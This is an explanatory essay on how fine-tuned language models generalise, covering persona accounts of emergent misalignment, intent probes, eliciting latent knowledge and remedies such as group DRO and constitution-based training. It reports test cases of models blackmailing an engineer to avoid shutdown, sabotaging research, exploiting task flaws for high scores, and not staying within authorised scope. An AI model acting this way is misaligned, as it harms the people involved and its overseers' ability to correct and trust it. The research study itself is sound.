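If the Assistant is like a person, training it to be narcissistic should also strengthen whatever tends to accompany narcissism in people. This forecast did better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Hunter and colleagues point out that this is about half of what one could hope for, since the correlation between models was only about 0.69. But correlations make weak forecasts look better than they are. The human pattern accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in ranks (the correlation squared), while another model accounts for about 48 per cent.

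The test may also be unfair. The researchers matched each trait to the nearest one that psychologists measure, and Claude Opus 5.5 then supplied the human correlations from its knowledge of psychology. Both steps could introduce errors. In addition, models learn about people from text that includes novels, film scripts and internet arguments, where traits may go together differently than they do in personality questionnaires.

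The third row of the table fits the account less well. A forecast that ignored which trait the researchers had trained, and assumed only the usual side effects of fine-tuning, predicted the changes much better than the human pattern did. Much of the change is therefore not a response to what the examples imply about a character. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general changes mostly moved the model back towards its pretrained version, as if any further training undid some of its post-training.

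This may help to explain the most worrying result. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made the models more willing to help with requests to harm someone, by 0.84 standard deviations. It also made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. Some of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning in general, because in Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on the other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, and fine-tuning on neutral examples raised it by 0.15. A character invented to fit the results, such as a helper who goes along with anything, would therefore probably explain at most part of the effect.

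The side effects also depended on the training method. Training on rewards and fine-tuning on example answers had only moderately similar side effects (0.42), even though both aimed at the same trait. Hunter and colleagues count this against the persona account, which does not explain it. A partial defence is that the two methods gave the models slightly different evidence about a character. The example answers came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and so contained traces of that model's other habits, whereas with rewards the models learned from answers they had produced themselves.

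Hunter and colleagues conclude that the account is "directionally correct" but far from complete. They ran each experiment only once, and two of their three models are small, so individual figures, such as the one for cooperation, could change if the experiments were repeated.

### The same trait on new subjects

Forecasts are much better for a narrower question, which is how far a single trait will spread from one subject to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and separately on flattering answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of subjects, they compared how often the models showed the trait on the subject they had trained on and on a new one:

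Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

This is the same kind of line that Miller and colleagues found for accuracy. It fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison (R² of at least 0.9), although the models came from different families. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less reliable, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

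Most training settings only moved a model along the line. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe advice on new subjects mainly because the model learned less unsafe advice in the first place. The slope β did change when the researchers trained only three of the network's layers. For unsafe medical advice that spread to do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. If 21 per cent of do-it-yourself answers were unsafe in both cases when half of the medical answers were, raising the medical rate to 90 per cent would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 50 per cent with the steeper slope and about 37 per cent with the shallower one. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

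The regular lines suggest that a model learns something like a general trait, which shows up across subjects. The effect of the layers is harder to reconcile with the persona account, because bad medical advice implies the same thing about its author whichever layers the developers adjust. This effect looks more like the inductive biases described earlier.

### A villain, or nobody in particular?

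Tagade and colleagues doubt that misaligned models have adopted a new character. They asked models "Who are you?" a hundred times after fine-tuning on various datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Most of the models often failed to name their developer and gave dozens of different kinds of answer. Nearly all also dropped to about chance at recognising their own writing. Tagade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had destabilised the Assistant without replacing it with a coherent villain.

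The speed of recovery supports the view that fine-tuning can disturb the Assistant character without replacing it. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, which is surprising because bad taste is weak evidence of malice. Its average score on four measures of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples then brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08, and correct answers to general-knowledge questions worked about as well as correct medical advice. A malicious character could also answer general-knowledge questions correctly, so those answers are poor evidence that the Assistant has reformed, but they might be enough to restore a character that had only been disturbed.

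The results of training on insecure code fit this explanation less well. After that training, GPT-4.1 mostly still identified itself correctly, unless the researchers told it to answer in the form of a Python string. Marks and colleagues could also reply that they never claimed the Assistant was a single, consistent person. But if their account is compatible with a consistently villainous character, an incoherent one and anything in between, it predicts less than it seems to.

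Some of what these models do looks like common sense. Someone who read 6,000 sabotaged programs would suspect the programmer, and would stop suspecting them after learning that the customers had asked for sabotaged programs. But the same reader would not expect the programmer to praise the Nazis in answer to a stranger's question. Real saboteurs usually have a particular motive and keep quiet about it. The models answer more like a stock villain, as one might expect from a system that has learned about people only from what they write.

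In a clearer example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued with "making paperclips". Writers on AI takeover have used that goal as an example for years, and Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

"Caricature" is therefore a fair description of the characters, but not of how training brings them out. Nothing in how a person would interpret the examples corresponds to the number lists with no sinister content, the negated instructions that still worked as triggers, or the influence of particular layers. Pretraining seems to have given these models a largely human set of characters and a way of moving between them that is only partly human.

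The harbour office could use inoculation by adding to each training prompt that the clerks had orders to leave out boats on trailers. The omissions would then no longer be a sign of carelessness, so the model should be less likely to become careless about dates and fees. The office would still need to check the dates and fees, and to repeat the check whenever it rewords the prompt.

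## If a model understands what was meant, does it act on it?

A tax adviser may be able to explain what a law is meant to achieve and still spend her days helping clients get round it. She has the legislators' concept, but it does not govern what she does. Asking someone to explain a concept or sort some cases can show whether they have it, but finding out whether it governs their behaviour requires checking whether they act differently when what was meant changes. The harbour office's model, for example, might state the new policy on boats on trailers correctly and still follow the old records.

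Writers on AI have argued for almost twenty years about whether it is harder to get a system to understand what was meant or to get it to act on that understanding. They have often also disagreed about what the other side had said.

### The genie and the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair and wants it to save his mother from a burning building. The device does not take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for outcomes in which she is as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

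People who hear "get my mother out" never consider such plans, so they do not notice how much the request leaves out. The son also cares about his mother's health and state of mind, and about whether her rescue harms others. He would accept the family dog's death, but perhaps not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. The Outcome Pump has no understanding, so the story is about how much information a goal must contain. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky denies that he ever thought a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values.

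The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to this kind of scenario, arguing that a system clever enough to be dangerous would recognise that a literal reading of its instructions was absurd. His claim about what the system would know is hard to dispute, because a machine that could outwit people would have to be good at predicting what they want. It would have little trouble interpreting "get my mother out".

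Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in 2013 with an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that a system may know what its makers meant and have no motive to do it. Programmers write the goal while the system is still simple, and their imperfect understanding of human values continues to determine what it does even after it understands those values better than they do. They could try telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough to work them out, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, before the system could understand what they meant by it.

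Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, similarly writes that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, which may not match what people intended. He discusses systems that would learn what to value, for instance from labelled examples. This avoids writing out a whole morality, but it has the same problem as the boat detector, because the examples may fit several goals.

Loosemore and Bensinger could both be right, since Loosemore was talking about what a clever system would know and Bensinger about what would motivate it. But Bensinger's argument fits language models less well than the machines he had in mind. Nobody writes a language model's goal separately from its knowledge, because the same training shapes both.

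### What Barnett claimed and what his critics replied

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, many people noticed that it understood requests sensibly and said that the older warnings had been wrong. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a more careful case, which depends on separating three achievements:

- an AI understands human values;
- people have a function that tells them how good any outcome is, openly and about as reliably as an ordinary person would;
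- an AI is motivated to maximise that function.

Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger never expected the first to be the difficulty, but claims that they expected both the second and the third to be hard. As evidence, he quotes Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

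According to Barnett, GPT-4 was well on the way to the second achievement, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He concludes that the three should now think alignment is easier than they used to. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. In a later comment, he put it more simply, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

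Soares recalled that people had always expected an AI to be able to work out what "value" meant by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, not just into its predictions. Nobody has a reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and complicated things are harder to put there than simple ones. In his view, even a perfect judge of outcomes would not solve this.

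Bensinger explained why motivation might be harder to train than knowledge. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training exposes its mistakes, but an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can predict the motion of the planets or the economy as well as any other. He also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

Part of this dispute is about what people said years ago, which Barnett himself considers less important than what they argue now. He is right that a model that reports its judgements is more useful than one that merely has them but, as his critics point out, this does not give any system a motive to act on those judgements.

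A model that judges plans as reliably as an ordinary person may also not be reliable enough for a powerful planner. Suppose the model judges plans sensibly but badly overrates one in a million. A planner that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of these, and it is likely to choose one because it picks the plan with the highest score. Ordinary conversations with GPT-4 did not involve such a search, so they are weak evidence of how reliable its judgement would be in one.

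Bensinger's contrast between beliefs and preferences is too sharp for language models. Post-training corrects behaviour as well as predictions, and a model that ignored what users meant would get poor ratings. This probably explains much of the good behaviour that impressed Barnett, but raters can correct only the behaviour they notice.

### Intent in a model's answers and activations

How closely do models' answers follow what users mean? Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, asked five open models to estimate quantities in areas such as travel, health and personal finance. Sometimes they changed what the user wanted to know, for instance by giving a different income in a question about tax. Sometimes they changed only the wording. They also repeated each prompt many times. They then divided the variation in the answers into three shares:

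share due to intent + share due to wording + remaining variation = 1.

Changes of intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the answers of two small Llama models and about 50 per cent in those of three larger models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Not all of the remaining variation is error, since there are many reasonable estimates of, say, the cost of a trip. Consistently wrong answers can also score well on this measure. If a model's answers do not follow the user's intent, the measure cannot show whether the model missed the intent or recognised it but did not act on it.

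Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, therefore looked inside six open models. In the test messages, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Only the opening shows which they want. For example, they may say that they rarely show their work but are proud of this piece, or that they would rather hear about the flaws now. The rest of the message is identical. Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each intent.

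Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, on each model's internal activity just before it replied. To check that the probe wasn't just picking up particular words, Kwon trained it on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier given only the words of the messages scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen model tested, the probe scored 74 per cent at the sixth layer and 100 per cent at the twenty-fourth. It also reached 100 per cent in all the other models.

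Only the people who wanted criticism had made a request, so the probe might have been detecting the request itself. When both groups made an explicit request, the probe still scored between 90 and 100 per cent in four models, compared with 69 per cent for words alone. In another test, nobody stated a preference, but one person said that the object was a birthday present for their mother and another that it was going in their portfolio. The probe identified the intent correctly in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for words alone. It also scored 99 per cent on two models before any post-training, so the distinction came from pretraining.

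Kwon then checked how often the models respected a wish for recognition by not offering feedback. Kwon identified offers of feedback with a word list, which agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88 per cent of a sample. The last column of the table shows the results when Kwon used activation steering to push the models' internal activity towards "wants recognition".

| Model | Probe accuracy | Wish respected | Wish respected with steering |
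|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Steering clearly changed the first three models, but the gains in the others were small enough that they could be due to chance. In the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random pushes of the same strength had as large an effect as steering.

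The intent influenced the first three models' answers, but less than it should have, given how clearly the probe could detect it. They offered feedback to between 35 and 43 per cent of the people who wanted recognition, and to between 68 and 80 per cent of those who asked for criticism. These models may have learned in post-training that offering help is usually welcome.

The steering results are also less clear than the table suggests. The same push reduced feedback for people who had asked for it, from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in another. A model steered in this way therefore disregards explicit requests, even if, as Kwon argues, the push does more than suppress feedback. Kwon's evidence is that the direction of the push is almost at right angles to the one that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. With a different pair of intents,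 wanting a difficulty heard or wanting it solved, a probe could identify the intent fairly well (71 to 86 per cent), but random pushes changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

Specific instructions worked about as well as steering. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the person wanted raised its score from 65 to 93 per cent. The vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45 per cent, apparently because it prompted the model to help.

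All this is good evidence that a model can represent an intent without fully acting on it. But it comes from one researcher and fairly small, older models, half of which mostly respected the person's wish. A larger model, Qwen-32B, did so 78 per cent of the time.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a more serious case in 2025. A model exploited flaws in its tasks to get high scores, but when the testers asked, it said the user did not want this. It resembles the tax adviser more closely than Kwon's models do, because it could say what the user meant. However, it said so only afterwards, in answer to a direct question. A model might recognise cheating when asked, but not have considered whether it was cheating while it worked.

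Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If models always answered such questions honestly, people could at least find out when a model was doing something they did not want. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a system to report what it knows, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A fact is latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it directly.

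Suppose the harbour office trains a model to judge from photographs and sonar readings whether a boat's hull is sound. An inspector who cannot read sonar marks its answers using only the photographs. The model could become an honest reporter, which outputs its own conclusion about the hull, or a simulator, which outputs the conclusion the inspector would reach.

| Hull | Inspector believes | Honest reporter | Simulator |
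|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | sound | "sound" | "sound" |
| Crack visible in the photographs | cracked | "cracked" | "cracked" |
| Crack visible only to sonar | sound | "cracked" | "sound" |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of hull, the honest reporter and the simulator both get full marks, however many examples there are. If the office adds hulls of the third kind, the inspector marks the honest reporter wrong and the simulator right. The boat detector's designers could have collected pictures of boats on trailers and labelled them correctly, but here the inspector cannot correctly label the cases that would separate the two rules. The office could have some boats lifted out of the water and examined, but for many questions no better check is available.

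*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem formally. Let Y be the fact in question, D the agent's answer, E the evaluator's opinion and o everything the agent observes. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Its answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent:

P_A(Y = D | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y | o) for every possible value y,

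where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful. An agent is robustly capable over a range of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

Under certain assumptions, if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, it is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers then also rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator knows which answers are correct.

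The paper then considers evaluators whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure that a hull is cracked, but 90 per cent sure that the inspector will think it is sound. The expected reward is 0.1 for answering "cracked" and 0.9 for answering "sound". If training includes such cases, every robustly capable agent will give the dishonest answer.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It may then produce a simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof is short:

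1. During training, the evaluator is always right, so the goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" reward the same answers.
2. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore earns the highest possible reward in training.
3. An indifferent strategy may produce that agent.
4. Where the evaluator would be mistaken, the agent repeats the mistake even though it knows better.

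This is goal misgeneralisation applied to answering questions. "Impossibility" here means that such training cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem does not establish how likely the training is to produce a simulator, and the same strategy may instead produce an honest agent.

### Which assumptions does real training violate?

Real training is not indifferent in the ordinary sense, because networks are strongly biased towards some rules over others that fit the same data. This bias might reliably produce honest reporters. But the definition depends on what the developers know, so training still counts as indifferent if they do not know what the bias is.

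There are reasons to expect a model to favour either simulating an inspector or reporting honestly. Pretraining teaches it to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so it already has some of what it needs to simulate an inspector. But an honest reporter can use an estimate of the hull's condition that the model may need for other tasks anyway, while a simulator also has to work out what the inspector can see. Post-training may also select a persona that is candid about what it knows. Nobody has shown which of these effects is strongest.

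Real evaluators also make mistakes during training, although the impossibility theorem assumes they don't. If an agent can't predict these mistakes, it may still do best by answering honestly. But many human mistakes are predictable, such as approving of flattering answers. Training then resembles a worse case than the theorem's, in which every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

However, no real system is robustly capable, which would require the best possible answers under every condition considered. Suppose the inspector makes a predictable mistake on one hull in a thousand. A perfect simulator would then score at most 0.1 percentage points higher than an honest reporter, and training might end before that difference had any effect. Imperfect training could therefore leave a model more honest than the theorem about predictable mistakes suggests.

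The paper also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If a model's concepts do not match people's, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to their question. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, but in a harbour the answer "sound" may send a boat to sea.

The impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal activity, as Kwon's probes do. But a probe also has to learn from labelled examples. Kwon could label every message correctly because the intent was written into it. If the harbour office trained a probe on the inspector's labels, the probe might learn to detect either cracks or whatever the inspector would call a crack, because the labels fit both.

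## How can the intended generalisation be made more likely and doubtful cases be caught?

When two rules fit the examples equally well, as with the inspector's labels, developers can change the training to favour the intended rule. They can also postpone the choice and build a system that detects when the rules would give different answers, so that a person can decide.

### Adding the missing cases

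The obvious remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree, such as more boats ashore and more empty lakes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested this on pictures that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a car or truck, like those used to compare optimisers. The vehicle was meant to determine the label. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, models trained in the ordinary way or with either of two methods designed to resist shortcuts did no better than guessing on pictures where the two were unrelated. Their accuracy rose as the training set included more pictures in which digit and vehicle did not match.

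Training data for language models can lack such cases too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. "Behave well" and "behave well in a chat" fitted those examples equally well. In fictional tests where the models acted on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later added tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions to some of the chats. Although the tools were of no use for the users' requests, models trained on the new mixture improved somewhat faster on the fictional tests.

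People can add missing examples to training data only if they know what is missing. Murray and colleagues could balance Tülu 3's false inventions with true ones only because they had already found the pattern. Nobody can cover every case in advance, since twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

### Training for the worst group

If the awkward cases are present but rare, developers can give them more weight. The boat collection has four groups: 4,900 boats on water, 100 boats ashore, 100 pictures of water without a boat, and 4,900 pictures with neither. The water rule misclassifies only 2 per cent of all the pictures, but that includes every picture in the two small groups. A detector that recognised hulls and misclassified 5 per cent of each group would make more errors overall, but most people would prefer it.

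Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average error with the error on the worst group. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. By this measure the water rule has an error of 100 per cent and the hull detector an error of 5 per cent. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with large errors, and scales each parameter change by the weight of the example's group.

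Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average but 60.0 per cent on the worst group.

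Group DRO worked well only when Sagawa and colleagues also prevented the network from memorising its training images, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large parameters. Without such measures, a large network can memorise the images, and its training error is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. On a collection of celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training then both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds. Adding the same penalty to ordinary training lowered the score to 21.3 per cent, because the network could no longer store the rare images as exceptions, and learning a rule that covered them would have reduced the average error only slightly.

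They then tuned each method separately and compared group DRO with the simpler remedy of sampling every group equally often. The task with faces was to recognise blond hair, which was rare among the men. The task with sentence pairs was to judge whether one sentence contradicts the other, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue.

| Data | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
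|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain on the two image collections came from equal sampling, which is much easier to carry out than group DRO. Group DRO had a clear advantage on the sentence pairs. Both methods require a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues knew the groups for Waterbirds because they had chosen the backgrounds. The boat detector's designers would first have to suspect that it might rely on water, then record whether each of the 10,000 photographs contained any.

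### Looking for what stays constant

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a method that needs less information. The designers only divide the data by source, for example by harbour. The network has to find features for which the same final classifier is the best possible for every source.

Suppose 90 per cent of pictures with water show a boat at one harbour and 80 per cent at another. The best estimate of the chance of a boat, given water, then differs between the harbours, so no single classifier based on water is the best of its kind at both. If a blurred view of the hull gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time at each harbour, a single classifier based on hulls is the best of its kind at both. The method should therefore choose hulls, although water predicts boats better in all the data the designers have.

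Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the red and green digits described earlier to test this idea, and their method did far better on them than ordinary training. It had no such advantage in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, even in a simple linear setting, the method may need more sources of data than there are misleading features. They also showed that, with more complicated networks, it can fail badly when the new conditions differ enough from all the old ones, even though it was meant for that situation.

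The sources also have to differ in how reliably the unintended feature predicts the label. If 90 per cent of the pictures with water at every harbour show a boat, water predicts boats as consistently across harbours as hulls do, and adding more harbours of the same kind will not help.

### Removing a concept during training

Developers sometimes know which concept they want a model to ignore but have no examples that separate it from the intended one. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this in 2025. They look for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, decide which are unwanted, and remove those during fine-tuning. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some layer, and v is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

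h′ = h − (h · v) · v,

which has no component left along v. They stop removing the concept once training ends.

The two-number boat detector shows why this can have a lasting effect. If the water number is always 0 during training, the water weight stays at zero and the hull weight rises to 10. When the water number is no longer held at 0, the detector still multiplies it by zero, so the empty lake scores −10 and the dinghy on its trailer scores 10.

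Casademunt and colleagues used the method on models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, and it reduced harmful answers by about a factor of ten without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that discourages the model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. This method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six kinds of fine-tuning data, but the misalignment returned after prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A boat detector that could not use water might likewise come to rely on gulls or reflections.

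Both methods need someone to recognise the unwanted concept inside the network and to be right that it is unwanted. Inoculation prompting only requires developers to describe the bad behaviour in words. Hardly anyone would object to removing the concept of malice. Removing water would help the designers of the boat detector, but would ruin the detector for a harbour office that charges only for boats afloat.

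### Teaching reasons

Someone training a new clerk at that office would probably tell her that the office charges for moorings, so a boat counts if it takes one up, rather than show her 10,000 photographs. She could then work out that the dinghy on its trailer does not count and that the unmanned solar platform probably does, even if nobody had mentioned either.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies this approach to a language model. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and mostly explains its reasons instead of laying down rules. One of its arguments is that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the user, might generalise in an unintended way. It might learn that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking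 to, and behave accordingly elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to include reasons in the training responses, mostly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant had resisted the temptation, which had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant still resisted the temptation but usually discussed why.

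The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice that a model had rewritten to fit the constitution.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
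| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 3 million tokens | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned something closer to "resist this kind of temptation" than to the principle behind it.

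The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of examples. However, the added instructions could also have made the responses more cautious or deferential, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. The final rewriting may also have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and so far the evidence comes from one company testing its own models.

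They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the persona account, since a story gives evidence about a character without showing what it would do in the test.

Reasons are useful only to a learner that understands them. The original boat detector could not use a sentence about moorings, but a language model can, because it has already learned what people use moorings for. Reasons are also open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that when developers train a model to follow written principles, any ambiguity in the principles passes into the training signal. For example, the reason "it takes up a mooring" leaves open whether a boat tied to another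 boat should pay.

### Asking when the rules disagree

A good clerk who was unsure about that boat would ask. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted learning systems to do the same. Under the name inductive ambiguity identification, they described the problem of building a system that detects cases whose classification the training data leave open, and queries the user about them only when necessary. In the version of the tank story they use, the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. Such a system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

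MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) discusses one approach to this problem, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh defined in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Every answer a KWIK learner gives must be correct, with only a small permitted chance of failure. The learner may instead say "I don't know" and receive the right answer, but only a limited number of times.

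The simplest such learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. If all the remaining rules agree about a new case, it gives their answer. Otherwise it asks for the correct label and discards the rules that were wrong. The earlier rules for the boat detector included "hull", "water", "sunshine", "hull and water", and "at least two of the three". All five fit a photograph labelled "boat" that has all three features and one labelled "not boat" that has none.

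| New photograph | Hull | Water | Sunshine | Hull and water | Two of three | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinghy on a trailer, sunny | boat | not | boat | not | boat | asks, and hears "boat" |
| Yacht at sea, cloudy | boat | – | not | – | boat | asks, and hears "boat" |
| Car in a street, sunny | not | – | – | – | not | answers "not a boat" |
| Empty lake, sunny | not | – | – | – | boat | asks, and hears "not a boat" |

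After three questions only the hull rule is left, and the learner needs no more help. If it starts with |H| rules and the right one is among them, it asks at most |H| − 1 questions, because each question removes at least one rule. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the photographs, so unlike a held-out test score, it still applies to photographs taken in a boatyard.

Asking about doubtful cases becomes impractical when the learner considers too many possible rules. A learner that starts with all 64 labellings that fit the two examples has to ask about all six unseen combinations of features, because the remaining labellings always split evenly on any combination it hasn't asked about. With real photographs, a learner that considered every possible rule would have to ask about every new photograph.

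Even a restricted set of possible rules can be too large for a learner that may never guess wrongly. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several features at once, such as "hull and mast and rudder", chosen from n possible features. A learner that may guess can answer "no" whenever it is unsure. It is wrong only when the picture does show a boat, and each such mistake rules out at least one feature as a requirement, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that may never guess wrongly also has to ask in all the cases where "no" would have been right. The number of questions it needs can grow like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 features. Other researchers have studied learners that may make a few mistakes so that they can ask fewer questions.

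Designers could instead give the learner only a few rules, but then the right one may be missing. The learner in the table would confidently call a ship in a bottle a boat, because its one remaining rule checks only for a hull. If the designers didn't want ships in bottles to count as boats, none of the five rules would have expressed that.

Taylor and colleagues discuss several less strict methods and find gaps in each. A Bayesian classifier can give the rules different probabilities and report when the likely ones give different answers, but it needs suitable variables, such as one for the influence of light. Active learning methods, in which a system chooses which examples to have labelled, mostly rely on either simple rules or new cases that resemble the old ones. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the right one, say, 95 per cent of the time. But it relies on much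 the same assumption about new cases, and an error rate of one in twenty is too high if a single error could be disastrous.

### Letting new cases suggest the alternatives

Comparing rules on a particular collection of new cases is much easier than comparing them on every conceivable case. The designers may have thousands of unlabelled photographs from the boatyard, and they can treat two rules that agree on all of these as the same rule for now.

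Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, and his colleagues used this idea in a method they call concept extrapolation. They applied it to CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. Their agent explored levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards. It looked for goals that explained its earlier rewards equally well but would reward different things in the new levels, and found "get the coin" and "go right". It could then pursue both goals, or have a person choose which of two pictures deserved a high reward.

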